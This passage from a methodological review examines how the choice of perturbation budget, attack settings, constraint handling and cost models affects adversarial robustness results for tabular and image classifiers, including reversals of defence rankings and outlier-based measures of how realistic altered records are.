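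where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The schedule divides the run into stages and makes the steps ten times smaller at each new stage. With K = 10, ⌊10/7⌋ is 1, so each stage lasts only one step. The step sizes are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on, and all ten add up to about 0.11ε.

If the attack rescales each gradient to length 1, it can use only about a ninth of its budget. At an epsilon of 0.5, it moves the record by at most 0.056, not counting any change the repair makes. CPGD's result for RLN would then measure robustness at 0.056 and be weak evidence of robustness at 0.5. A sweep from 0.25 to 1 would test distances from 0.028 to 0.11, so accuracy could look flat even if the model failed at a distance of 0.2.

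The paper doesn't establish whether the condition on the gradient's length holds. If the attack follows the published formula, which multiplies the step size by the gradient without rescaling it, the distance also depends on how steep the loss is. Gradients with a length of about 9 would let the attack reach the edge of the budget, while gradients shorter than 1 would move the input less than 0.11ε. Short gradients are common when a model is very confident.

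The 2023 preprint makes it more likely that CPGD failed in 2024 because of its settings. In the preprint, CPGD lowered RLN's accuracy on the loan data to 1.9% at the same budget of 0.5, apparently against the same model, so the failure clearly isn't a fixed property of the method. The 2024 version must have differed in its number of steps, its step sizes or some other setting. With 100 steps, each stage of the published schedule lasts 14 steps, and the steps add up to about 1.56ε, more than enough to reach the edge. The preprint may have used a longer run like this, but that is a guess.

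### Why combining attacks helps

Whether CAPGD or MOEVA is the stronger attack depends on the data set. VIME's accuracy on the loan data is 2.6% under CAPGD and 24.1% under MOEVA, but on the botnet data it is 95.1% under CAPGD and 40.8% under MOEVA. A researcher who used only one of these attacks would therefore overestimate VIME's robustness on one of the two data sets.

CAA saves time by running CAPGD, the faster of its two attacks, before MOEVA. For RLN on the loan data, MOEVA alone took 50 seconds and CAA took 10, because CAPGD ran in about one second and left almost no records for MOEVA to attack.

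Adding a third attack can still lower the estimated accuracy. BF*, a search that divides each numeric feature into 150 bins, reduced STG's accuracy on the loan data to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% under CAA.

Records altered to fool one model can also reveal that an attack on another model is weak. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the loan data. Attacking the forest directly with MOEVA lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 22.3%, but records made to fool neural networks lowered it to 5.3%. The direct attack must therefore have missed successful changes for at least 17% of the records.

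### An attack that grew weaker as its budget grew

Step size can make the iterative attack BIM less successful as epsilon grows. In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues found that on several data sets, BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer rose with epsilon at first and then fell. It dropped from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE, a physics data set, and from about 35% to almost zero at the largest budget on the breast cancer data.

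On MiniBooNE, BIM succeeded on 100% of the records at the smaller budget, so the true success rate at the larger budget must also be 100%. BIM missed errors on about 60% of the records at the larger budget because the attack failed to find them, not because the model became more robust.

He and colleagues reran BIM with a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.2 and 20 steps instead of 10. The success rate then stayed high at large budgets on every data set where it had previously dropped. This confirms that the attack's settings caused the drop, but the researchers changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show whether the smaller steps or the extra steps prevented it.

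The original step size is also uncertain. The set-up sections of both the preprint and the journal version give it as ε divided by the number of steps, or 0.1ε. The journal version's discussion of the anomaly gives it as 0.2. That could be a fixed distance on the min-max scale or a fifth of epsilon:

| Reading of the original step size | Step at ε = 0.3 | Step at ε = 1 | Total length of ten steps at ε = 1 |
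|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1ε | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2ε | 0.06 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

Under all three readings, BIM could reach the edge of its budget, so it didn't stop short as CPGD may have done. He and colleagues suggest that its steps grew with epsilon until the attack jumped past the regions where the model makes errors. This explanation fits the first two readings better, because a fixed step of 0.2 wouldn't grow between budgets of 0.3 and 1.

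As the paper defines it, BIM returns the record it reaches after the last step, which may have made overshooting worse. If the fourth step fools the model and the tenth doesn't, the attack fails. CAPGD avoids part of this problem by keeping the record with the highest loss so far. He et al. didn't test whether doing the same would fix BIM.

They also attribute the fall to gradient saturation, a separate problem from overshooting. When a model is very confident, its gradient can be almost zero even though a nearby input would be misclassified. BIM uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient still produces a full step, possibly in a poor direction. If rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, the record doesn't move, and accuracy would stay at its clean level however large epsilon is.

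Researchers call this gradient masking when it hides a model's errors from gradient attacks. Attacks that don't need gradients, or that start from a different point, can reveal it. PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random start, and the paper doesn't report the same fall for PGD. If the two attacks used the same steps, this suggests that BIM's starting point also contributed. But He and colleagues didn't report the size of the gradients, so saturation remains a conjecture.

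### When invalid records raise the measured accuracy

A larger budget can also make an attack produce more invalid records. Suppose a model classifies 100 records correctly before an attack. At an epsilon of 0.25, the attack changes the model's prediction on 50 of them, and all 50 altered records are valid. At an epsilon of 1, it changes the prediction on 90, but only 30 of those altered records are valid. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 70% on a benchmark that counts invalid records as correctly classified, even though the attack changed more predictions.

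Simonetto and colleagues describe a related limitation of CAA. A large epsilon can lead the attack to invalid records if the permitted ranges of some features conflict with the relations between them. This may explain why STG's accuracy on the loan data rose when the budget increased from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't test that explanation, and the large first step of 2ε could also have caused the rise.

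The 2023 phishing experiments come closer to a test. When epsilon doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, TabTransformer's accuracy under CPGD rose when the attacker didn't know the relations between features, but fell when the attacker did. The model and the budgets were the same in both cases, so the attacker's ignorance of the relations caused the rise, most likely because the attack produced invalid records. Counting the altered records that fooled the model but broke a relation would confirm this explanation.

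## What a single epsilon hides when attacks or defences are compared

Researchers often compare attacks or defences at a single epsilon. The result may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller epsilon, even if the attack works well and its altered records are valid.

A defence is stable if its advantage persists as epsilon changes. Without feature constraints, every defence fails at a large enough epsilon, so a defence can be called stable only over a stated range of budgets. An attack is stable if its success rate and its rank among other attacks persist across budgets, random seeds and settings. BIM was not stable against FT-Transformer, because its success at large budgets depended on its step size and number of steps.

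### Rankings can reverse at any set of budgets

Risse and colleagues prove that a ranking at one budget guarantees nothing about the ranking at another. For any two finite sets of positive budgets with no value in common, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error under attack at every budget in the first set, and the other does at every budget in the second. In their construction, both classifiers classify every unaltered record correctly.

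A small example has T₁ = {0.05, 0.15} and T₂ = {0.10, 0.20}. Two lending models look only at scaled income. Model A approves anyone with an income of at least 0.3, and model B anyone with at least 0.7. Four past borrowers defaulted, with incomes of 0.11, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.23. Four repaid, with incomes of 0.74, 0.82, 0.84 and 1.00. Both models classify all eight correctly, but a perfect attack gives these robust accuracies:

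| Epsilon | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 87.5% | A |
| 0.10 | 75% | 87.5% | B |
| 0.15 | 75% | 62.5% | A |
| 0.20 | 50% | 62.5% | B |

At these budgets, an attack can fool A only on the borrowers who defaulted and B only on those who repaid, because the other records are too far from that model's boundary. We can therefore shape the two curves separately, by placing each group of records at whatever distances produce the ranking we want. The proof uses the same construction for sets of any size.

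The theorem shows that such data exist, but not that they are common. Because they exist, a model's higher accuracy at 0.1 does not guarantee higher accuracy at 0.2.

The norm can change the ranking too, even for linear models, because changing it rescales each model's curve by its own factor. Suppose one model uses only income and has a margin of 0.12 on every record, in both L-infinity and L2. Another uses two features with equal weight and has a margin of 0.10 on every record in L-infinity, which is 0.14 in L2. The one-feature model is then more robust in L-infinity but less robust in L2. Risse and colleagues give an example in which two linear models' curves cross in L2 but never in L-infinity.

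### Reversals on real images

Evidence that this happens with real data comes mostly from images. The oldest results here date from 2020, so they don't show how current defences perform. Risse and colleagues attacked five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of colour photographs. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified under L-infinity attack, so lower is better:

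| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin penalty plus adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin penalty for two norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training has the lowest error of the four defences at 1/255, at 0.38 against 0.43 for the robust-loss method. At 8/255 it has the highest, at 0.92 against 0.73 for the robust-loss method. Both budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10 studies, which typically use 10/255 or less.

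The size of the benefit over standard training also changes with epsilon. Adversarial training lowers the error by 22 points at 1/255, 31 at 4/255 and only 8 at 8/255. The robust-loss method lowers it by 17, 42 and 27 points.

Developers trained these networks to resist different norms and budgets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The errors were also measured with PGD, which can miss changes that would have succeeded. The one-point gap between 0.92 and 0.91 is too small to show which defence is worst.

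Readers of most papers from that period could not have checked for such reversals. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single threshold and five at a few. Only five examined a wide range, and three of those studied randomised smoothing, a defence that gives each input its own guaranteed radius.

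Newer image models show the same problem. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defences for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, at ten budgets each. They used AutoAttack, a package of four attacks used by the main image leaderboard. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places.

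Reversals are more common under some norms than others, though. The researchers looked for pairs of defences that swap places beyond the leaderboard's usual budget and found only one pair in L-infinity. Many L-infinity rankings at the usual budget would therefore hold at a moderately larger one.

### Overfitting to the training budget

Adversarial training also needs an epsilon, and researchers often test a defence at the same value, which can favour the defence. Suppose that training at an epsilon of 0.1 moves every margin from 0.05 to 0.11. Robust accuracy at 0.1 rises from zero to 100%, but at 0.12 it is still zero. A test at 0.1 alone would make the defence look like a complete solution, although it added only 0.06 to each margin.

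The bends that Risse and colleagues found in two curves near the training budget of 0.1 may be a mild case of this. The two models were trained on images from the MNIST family, one on digits and the other on clothing. They report no similar bend for models trained on traffic signs or CIFAR-10, which had much smaller training budgets. They note that plotting the curve can detect overfitting but can't prevent it.

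A simple check for overfitting is to test a defence at epsilons below and above the one used in training. Accuracy should fall gradually as epsilon passes the training value if the defence has learned something general, and suddenly if it has overfitted.

### Defences for tabular models

The clearest reversal on tabular data comes from *Tabular Bench*. Simonetto and colleagues trained five networks with and without adversarial training, and with and without synthetic records from six data augmentation methods. When they used augmentation, each training batch was half real and half synthetic. When they also used adversarial training, they attacked half of the real records and half of the synthetic ones.

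The table shows robust accuracy on the phishing data at an L2 budget of 0.5. The last column gives the best result from any of the six augmentation methods combined with adversarial training.

| Model | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial training plus augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 | 56.7 | 66.0 |
| RLN | 10.8 | 56.2 | 66.1 |
| VIME | 49.5 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| STG | 58.0 | 90.0 | 85.6 |
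| TabNet | 11.0 | 91.8 | 89.9 |

For TabNet at a budget of 0.5, adversarial training alone beats adversarial training with augmentation by 1.9 points. At a budget of 5, its accuracy drops to 0%, while the version with augmentation stays above 40%.

Adversarial training alone improves TabNet's accuracy by about 81 points at a budget of 0.5 but not at all at a budget of 5, where the undefended model still had 1.6% accuracy in the 2024 sweeps.

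TabNet is the only one of the five architectures for which the better defence clearly changes with epsilon. Augmentation helps TabTransformer, RLN and VIME at an epsilon of 0.5, and Simonetto and colleagues report that it also helps them as epsilon grows. STG does better without augmentation at 0.5, and the paper doesn't report that augmentation helps it as epsilon grows.

#### Why TabNet's two defences were hard to compare

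The reversal is less surprising once we look at the legitimate addresses, which the robust accuracies leave out. A model can score well by calling almost everything phishing. From the published accuracies on both classes, we can work out how each version of TabNet treats legitimate addresses:

| Training | Phishing correct, no attack | Phishing correct, ε = 0.5 | Legitimate correct, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
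| Standard | 93% | 11% | 95% |
| Adversarial | 99% | 92% | 41% |
| Adversarial, with CTGAN records | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Standard, with WGAN records | 100% | 95% | 23% |

CTGAN and WGAN generate synthetic records. CTGAN gave the best result for adversarially trained TabNet at a budget of 0.5, so the CTGAN version is probably the one that kept more than 40% at a budget of 5.

Adversarial training alone produced a model that flags 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing, which gives it high accuracy on the phishing class before the attack. At a budget of 0.5, the attack lowers that accuracy by 7.7 points, but lowers the CTGAN version's by only 0.2 points. The CTGAN version was therefore already more stable at 0.5 if we measure the accuracy lost rather than the accuracy that remains.

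The version with the highest robust accuracy in the table had no adversarial training and flags more than three quarters of legitimate addresses. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every input, as TabNet with adversarial training and CTGAN records does on the intensive-care data, where it predicts death for every patient. Its robust accuracy on the patients who died is 100%, and would be at any epsilon, but its accuracy over all patients is 9%. Simonetto and colleagues exclude such collapsed models from their main figures, but these models would top a leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy alone.

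A perfectly flat curve can therefore come from a useless model. Checking clean accuracy on both classes reveals this, while testing more budgets doesn't.

#### Defences for foundation models

Djilani and colleagues tested two ways to defend tabular foundation models, which make predictions from labelled rows in their context. One is adversarial fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The other, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

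1. Split the labelled rows into several parts, and hold one part out.
2. Attack the held-out rows, with the remaining rows as the model's context.
3. Put the altered rows back into the context with their original labels.
4. Repeat with another part held out, and keep the altered rows as the new context.

Each altered row starts from its clean version, so repeated rounds can't push it beyond the budget. The defence raised robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. It also did better than fine-tuning, which helped foundation models only a little.

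The defence was built with an epsilon of 0.3 and attacked with 0.5. Using a larger budget for the attack is a fairer test than using the same one for both, because a defence that only moved the margins just past 0.3 would gain little at 0.5. But a single pair of budgets can't show where the benefit ends. The defence gained 31 points at 0.5, but it could still work at 1 or fail at 0.6.

Djilani and colleagues also compare the 41.2% with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG, whose lead may partly reflect the same one-sided scoring. The closest match to that STG in *Tabular Bench*, at 81.2%, uses adversarial training and CTGAN records, and it labels about 58% of the borrowers who repaid as likely to default. If this is the model in the comparison, a lender could not easily use it.

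### The same epsilon, a different protocol

Two studies can use the same epsilon and still reach opposite conclusions, because they treat invalid records differently. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, held the model, data and L-infinity budget of 0.1 fixed and varied the rules. They ran CAPGD for ten steps under four protocols:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the feature constraints.
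- **Filtered:** a check removes invalid records after the attack.
- **Repaired:** the attack corrects some constraints after each step, such as the formula for a loan's instalment.
- **Repaired and locked:** the attack also leaves alone any feature outside the attacker's control.

Fraud is rare, so the researchers measure performance with PR-AUC, which shows how well a model ranks fraudulent records above legitimate ones. Higher is better. They also count valid flips, meaning altered records that change the prediction and meet every constraint. These are averages over three random seeds for a neural network without a defence:

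| Protocol | Loans: valid flips | Loans: PR-AUC | Online payments: valid flips | Online payments: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Filtered | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Repaired | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Repaired and locked | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

On the loan data, an attack that respects the constraints from the start finds about 2,800 valid flips among roughly 27,000 test records, over 700 times as many as remain after filtering. The model looks almost unaffected under filtering because the filtered attack rarely produces valid records, not because the model is robust.

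The nominal budget is the same throughout, but the repair may move a record slightly past it. In the published procedure, the attack clips each record to within epsilon, then recalculates the instalment without clipping again, so the instalment can move by more than 0.1.

On the loan data, locking features raised the number of valid flips by 761. The unlocked attack can make any change the locked one can, so it must have missed at least that many valid flips on average, probably because it wasted changes on features whose constraints it didn't repair.

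For online payments, locking reduced the valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3, as expected. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relies mostly on features that an attacker can't change. Another possibility is that a ten-step attack searches poorly within the few features that remain.

#### Rankings and seeds in FraudBench

The protocol also changed which type of model looked best. Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, so they could include XGBoost. On the online payments data, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) under the unconstrained attack and XGBoost had the lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548) and the neural network had the lowest (0.432).

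This reversal is probably weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. The paper describes filtering as discarding invalid records, but with CAPGD the filtered score on online payments equals the clean score even though no attacked record was valid. The code presumably scores the original record whenever the attacked one is invalid. If so, the filtered ranking is close to a ranking of clean performance, and XGBoost leads because it is better at detecting fraud when almost all the scored records are unaltered.

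Seeds matter most when fraud is very rare. One credit-card data set in the benchmark has only about ten fraudulent records in each test set. On this data set, the undefended network's PR-AUC under attack was 0.598 with a standard deviation of 0.262 across seeds, while adversarial training gave 0.580 with a deviation of 0.225. The difference of 0.018 is too small relative to these deviations to show which is better.

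On the loan data, by contrast, adversarial training raised PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316, and the result was stable across seeds, with deviations of 0.004 or less. It is unclear whether the result would hold across budgets, because the researchers trained and tested at the same perturbation scale.

### Reporting the whole curve

The direct remedy is to report robust accuracy at many budgets. Risse and colleagues recommend robustness curves as the standard way to compare models. A reader can then see where two curves cross, how far apart they are and whether either changes suddenly near the training budget.

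A bounded attack such as PGD needs a new run for each point on the curve of accuracy against epsilon, while one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the distances needed to plot every point. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that accuracy at a preset epsilon is often a bad measure of robustness and that these distances are more informative. The distances show which records are fragile, as well as how many.

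However, the distances are only as accurate as the search that finds them. Liang and colleagues recorded the step at which two of AutoAttack's methods found their best results on 173 images. That step varied from image to image. The default limit often ended the search too early, and even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were sometimes too low. A curve built from unfinished searches would be too high.

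#### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues reduce this problem by combining several minimum-norm attacks and keeping, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of them found. Running every attack at full length would take a lot of computation, so they divide a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the model) among the attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates queries where they improve the combined curve most per query.

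They built versions with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, using 17 image models to choose the attacks and 13 others to test them. When they compared whole curves, the 12,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models in L2 and on 10 in L-infinity.

The combination was best over the whole curve, but not always at AutoAttack's usual single budget. There it was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models in L2 but on only five in L-infinity, where AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

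Estimating the curve takes a moderate number of queries. AutoAttack used between about 200 and 7,600 queries per image at one budget, depending mainly on how many images it broke early, and repeating it at ten budgets can take far more than 12,000. More queries can only lower an estimated curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, further queries on the new defence can't reverse the result. A better attack on the established defence still could, because its curve is an estimate too.

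The main obstacle for tables is that all the attacks in this collection need gradients, so they don't work on XGBoost or random forests. They also don't enforce relations between features. A tabular version would need searches such as MOEVA and would have to compute distances from valid records only.

#### Turning a curve into one number

To rank models on a leaderboard, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that has the best distance any defence achieved on each image. The result doesn't depend on one chosen epsilon.

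The area has a simple meaning. If the curve runs from 0 to a largest budget E, a record with margin m(x) adds min(m(x), E) to the total, so

area = average of min(m(x), E).

The area under the curve of accuracy against epsilon is an average margin, so one large margin can offset several small ones. Suppose one model has margins of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.60 on four records, and another has 0.15 on all four. With E = 0.60, the areas are 0.178 and 0.150, so the first model ranks higher. But at an epsilon of 0.1, it keeps only 25% accuracy, while the second keeps 100%.

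The ranking of two of the CIFAR-10 defences depends on which summary is used. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack left one with 71.1% accuracy and the other with 58.9%. On the area-based index, the second scored slightly higher, 60.4 against 59.5, because it stays more accurate at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues accept that the area doesn't show at which budgets a model is robust, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

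The index sets E at the budget where the best possible curve reaches zero. In a table with locked features, the curve may never reach zero, so someone has to choose E. A larger E gives more weight to the records that no attack can change, so the choice brings back some of the arbitrariness the index was meant to remove.

### The case for a fixed epsilon

The main advantage of a fixed epsilon is comparability. Zeng and colleagues credit image benchmarks with showing the value of shared, fixed protocols. If each research group chose its own budgets, readers could compare results only where the budgets overlapped. But benchmark designers can fix a list of budgets as easily as a single one. They could still base the official ranking on one of them, as long as they published results for the others.

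Computing time is a more serious objection. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that curves take a great deal of it for large models and data sets. The same is true for tabular data when the attack includes a genetic search. *Tabular Bench* evaluates more than 200 models at a budget of 0.5, but its sweeps cover only two defended versions of each architecture on each data set.

Researchers can often recover part of the curve without any new runs. If an attack with a budget of 0.5 changes a prediction using an alteration of size 0.2, the record is vulnerable at every budget from 0.2 upwards. Saving these sizes therefore gives an upper estimate of accuracy at all budgets below 0.5. This works well for MOEVA, which searches for small changes, but badly for PGD, which tends to use its whole budget even when a smaller change would be enough.

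Another way to save compute is to run a full sweep only where it could change the decision. If two defences are 40 points apart at several budgets, a finer curve is unlikely to matter. If they are two points apart, as TabNet's were, testing a few more budgets may be more useful than running another random seed.

A single epsilon makes most sense when it matches a known limit on the attacker. Suppose a system rejects any application in which the stated income differs from tax records by more than 5%. Accuracy at larger budgets is then irrelevant, so a defence that is more accurate only at those budgets offers no benefit. But the values of 0.5 and 0.3 common in tabular studies don't come from limits of this kind. Even a real limit is usually uncertain, so it helps to test values on either side.

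### A curve from one weak attack

Testing a weak attack at more budgets doesn't make it stronger. On the botnet data, RLN's whole curve from epsilon 0.5 to 5 was about 94 points too high, so it was as misleading as a single result.

A weak attack can also reverse a comparison, because it may be weaker against one model than another. Djilani and colleagues attacked the two foundation models on the phishing data with epsilon fixed at 0.5. Under the gradient attack CAPGD, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy and TabPFNv2 only 47.6%. Under CAA, which adds the genetic search, TabICL fell to 20.2% and TabPFNv2 to 25.2%, so TabICL went from 35 points ahead to five points behind.

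In these experiments, searching for longer reduced accuracy more than raising epsilon did. Both models' accuracy hardly changed when epsilon rose from 0.5 to 1, but fell by more than half when the number of generations rose from 50 to 200.

A weak attack can only overstate robustness, so one attack that succeeds on enough records is sufficient to show that a defence fails at a given budget. To show that one defence beats another, researchers need attacks that are strong against the apparent winner, and should spend their extra search effort on that defence. For TabICL, that would have meant adding the genetic search before reporting its 35-point lead.

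## Whether the altered records stay realistic, and budgets stated as cost

An attack may need an epsilon so large that the altered record is no longer realistic. He et al. give an example from German Credit, a data set of bank loans. The attack raises a loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, lengthens it from 24 to 31.3 months and lowers the borrower's age from 64 to 58.6, which changes the model's prediction from repayment to default. The loan nearly doubles and its term is no longer a whole number of months, yet He et al. call such changes minor yet realistic. Each change is only about 0.1 on a min-max scale.

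Whether this matters depends on why we limit the attack. We need to compare altered records with real ones if the limit is meant to keep them from standing out, and we need prices for the changes if it is meant to represent what an attacker can afford.

### Four measures of imperceptibility

In their 2024 study, He and colleagues proposed four numerical measures of how noticeable an attack is, which they later used in *TabAttackBench*. Lower is better for all four:

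- **Proximity** is the distance between the original and altered records, in L2 for the benchmark.
- **Sparsity** is the number or share of features that change, so a low value means a sparse change.
- **Deviation** is the distance from the bulk of the data, allowing for correlations between features.
- **Sensitivity** adds up the numeric changes after dividing each by its feature's standard deviation, Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / σⱼ. A change of $1,000 counts for more in a column whose values lie close together.

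Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance,

MD(x′) = √((x′ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x′ − μ)),

where μ is the average record and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. A record is an outlier if MD² exceeds a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution, which depends on the number of features.

Suppose age and years of work experience have a correlation of 0.9. Someone one standard deviation above average on both has an MD² of 1.05. Someone one standard deviation above average in age but one below in experience has an MD² of 20. The usual 5% cut-off for two features is 5.99, so only the second person counts as an outlier. However, both are the same distance from the average record in L2 and in L-infinity.

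The benchmark's definitions conflict on whether to measure distance from the average record or from the original one, but its results suggest the average. On the jm1 software data, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 0% of features against logistic regression, yet its outlier rate was at least 16% for every model. Some unaltered records must therefore count as outliers, so an attack's outlier rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the original records.

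### How many altered records are outliers

These are the outlier rates that He and colleagues report, as ranges over the four models. The L-infinity attacks are FGSM, BIM and PGD.

| Data | L-infinity attacks | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Adult | at or near 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| jm1 | 100% | 52–83% | 16–78% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

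Carlini-Wagner's outlier rates are low partly because some of its attacks failed. On COMPAS, it was less successful than the L-infinity attacks and moved records by an average L2 distance of only 0.00 to 0.07, too little to make them look much more unusual than before. The Electricity results are stronger evidence that an attack can succeed without producing outliers, because Carlini-Wagner fooled three of the four models there on nearly every record.

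As with the house_16H distances, some of these results must come from budgets other than the common ones. PGD's average L2 distance against the MLP on Adult was 4.42, but the common L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows an L2 distance of at most 3.07 over 105 columns. The plateau rule had selected an epsilon of 1 for that combination, which would explain the result.

Much of that distance may be random noise. PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns on Adult, while FGSM and BIM changed almost none when they attacked neural networks. PGD's random start is a likelier cause than its projection step, which He and colleagues credit. The start adds a random amount to every column, and clipping to the range 0 to 1 would undo about half of those changes. With an epsilon of 1 and 99 one-hot columns, the remaining noise would have an L2 length of about √(99/6), or 4.1.

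A small epsilon doesn't guarantee a realistic record either. On the Higgs physics data, the L-infinity attacks moved records an L2 distance of only 0.19 to 0.25, or less than 0.05 per feature if spread evenly, yet most of their outlier rates were still 100%. These attacks ignore how the features normally vary together.

#### What this means for the plateau rule

The plateau rule chooses epsilon from the success rate alone. For FGSM on COMPAS, it selected 0.3 for three models and 0.5 for the fourth, and every altered record was an outlier. A court or bank that screened its inputs for outliers could catch all of these records, so the success rate would greatly overstate its risk.

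An evaluator could plot the outlier rate beside the success rate at each epsilon, and note where the outlier rate rises well above that of unaltered records. Beyond that point, further successes may depend on records that a simple outlier check would flag. But the check also flags unusual records of real people, and it can miss an impossible record, such as an ordinary-looking loan whose instalment doesn't match its terms.

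Combining the measures into one score can hide the problem. He and colleagues use a harmonic mean, on which DeepFool gives the best balance of success and imperceptibility. A harmonic mean depends most on the lowest value, and low values are good here, so one good result can hide poor ones, although they chose this mean to make a poor result on any measure show. If an attack scores 0.5 for proximity, 0.5 for sparsity, 1 for deviation and 0.01 for sensitivity, its overall score is 0.04, which makes it look almost imperceptible even though every altered record is an outlier.

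### The case for limiting cost instead

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that imperceptibility is the wrong goal for tabular data. Their example is a fraudster trying to get a $200 payment past a detector. It is unclear whether changing the amount to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, would be perceptible. It also may not matter, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment through has succeeded, however large the change.

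They propose to limit what the attacker spends. A cost-bounded attacker looks for a feasible record x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where c is the cost of turning x into x′ and epsilon is now a sum of money. In their experiments, the total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. Unlike a norm, c can make an increase more expensive than a decrease, and it can give each category change its own price.

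A cost budget still treats every success as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues therefore also define a utility-bounded attacker, who cares about profit. If a successful attack brings in g(x′), its utility is

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the attacker goes ahead only if u(x′) ≥ τ, the smallest acceptable profit. When the gain is the same whatever the alteration, this becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. Each record then has its own budget, and valuable records have larger ones.

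#### An example in dollars

For online payments, they price a change of device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20. Suppose a fraudster has three payments that the detector would block without these changes:

| Payment | Changes needed | Cost | Budget of $10 | Budget of $30 | Must not lose money (τ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | email | $0.20 | attack | attack | attack, profit $14.80 |
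| $15 | card and device | $20.10 | no attack | attack, loss $5.10 | no attack |
| $200 | card and device | $20.10 | no attack | attack, profit $179.90 | attack, profit $179.90 |

With a budget of $10, the fraudster misses the most profitable payment. With $30, the fraudster also makes an attack that loses money. One-hot encoding would treat the card change and the device change as the same size, even though one costs 200 times as much as the other.

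Changing the email and device together costs $0.30, and the next possible change costs $20. Every budget from $0.30 to just under $20 therefore allows the same records, and the true robust accuracy can't change in that range. Kireev and colleagues tested budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30, so a perfect attack would give the same accuracy at the first three.

### Results on three data sets

Their attack changes one feature at a time. At each step, it picks the change that most raises the model's score for the attacker's target class per dollar. The attack doesn't need gradients, so it also works on XGBoost. On the payments data, its successful records usually cost the same as the cheapest possible ones, although a few cost over 100 times as much.

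The three data sets show how much the choice of budget matters:

- **Twitter accounts.** The attacker disguises bots by buying activity such as likes and retweets. Averaged over three models, the success rate was 80% with a budget of $1,000, 85% with $10,000 and 87% with no limit. When the attack also had to pay for itself, the rate was only 22%.
- **Online payments.** The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. Nearly every attack on TabNet succeeded.
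- **Home loans.** The average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. The researchers count the whole loan as gain, which in effect assumes that the borrower never repays it.

On the Twitter data, raising the budget above $1,000 hardly changes the attack's success rate, but most of those successful attacks would lose money. The 22% figure depends heavily on the researchers' use of an account's follower count as the gain, which amounts to a dollar per follower.

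#### Training against a cost budget

Kireev and colleagues also trained TabNet to resist each kind of attacker. On the payments data, training against a $30 budget lowered accuracy from 77% to 66%. A model that ignored all three changeable features did better, at 68.5%. Its accuracy is the same at every budget, because attackers in this threat model can change only the features it ignores.

Training with budgets of $1, $3 and $10 gave accuracies of 73%, 72% and 69%, although a real attacker could make the same changes under all three. To make training fast, the researchers let the attack make part of a category change for part of its price. With $10, it can move halfway from one card type to another, which no real attacker can do.

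On the home loans, training against a fixed cost budget gave little protection from profit-seeking attackers, and one model trained this way raised their average profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked better, and it also improved robustness against attackers with a fixed budget. With τ set at $1 million, this training protected only loans above that amount, yet the attack success rate fell by 40% and accuracy stayed at 68%.

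### Whose costs, and how certain

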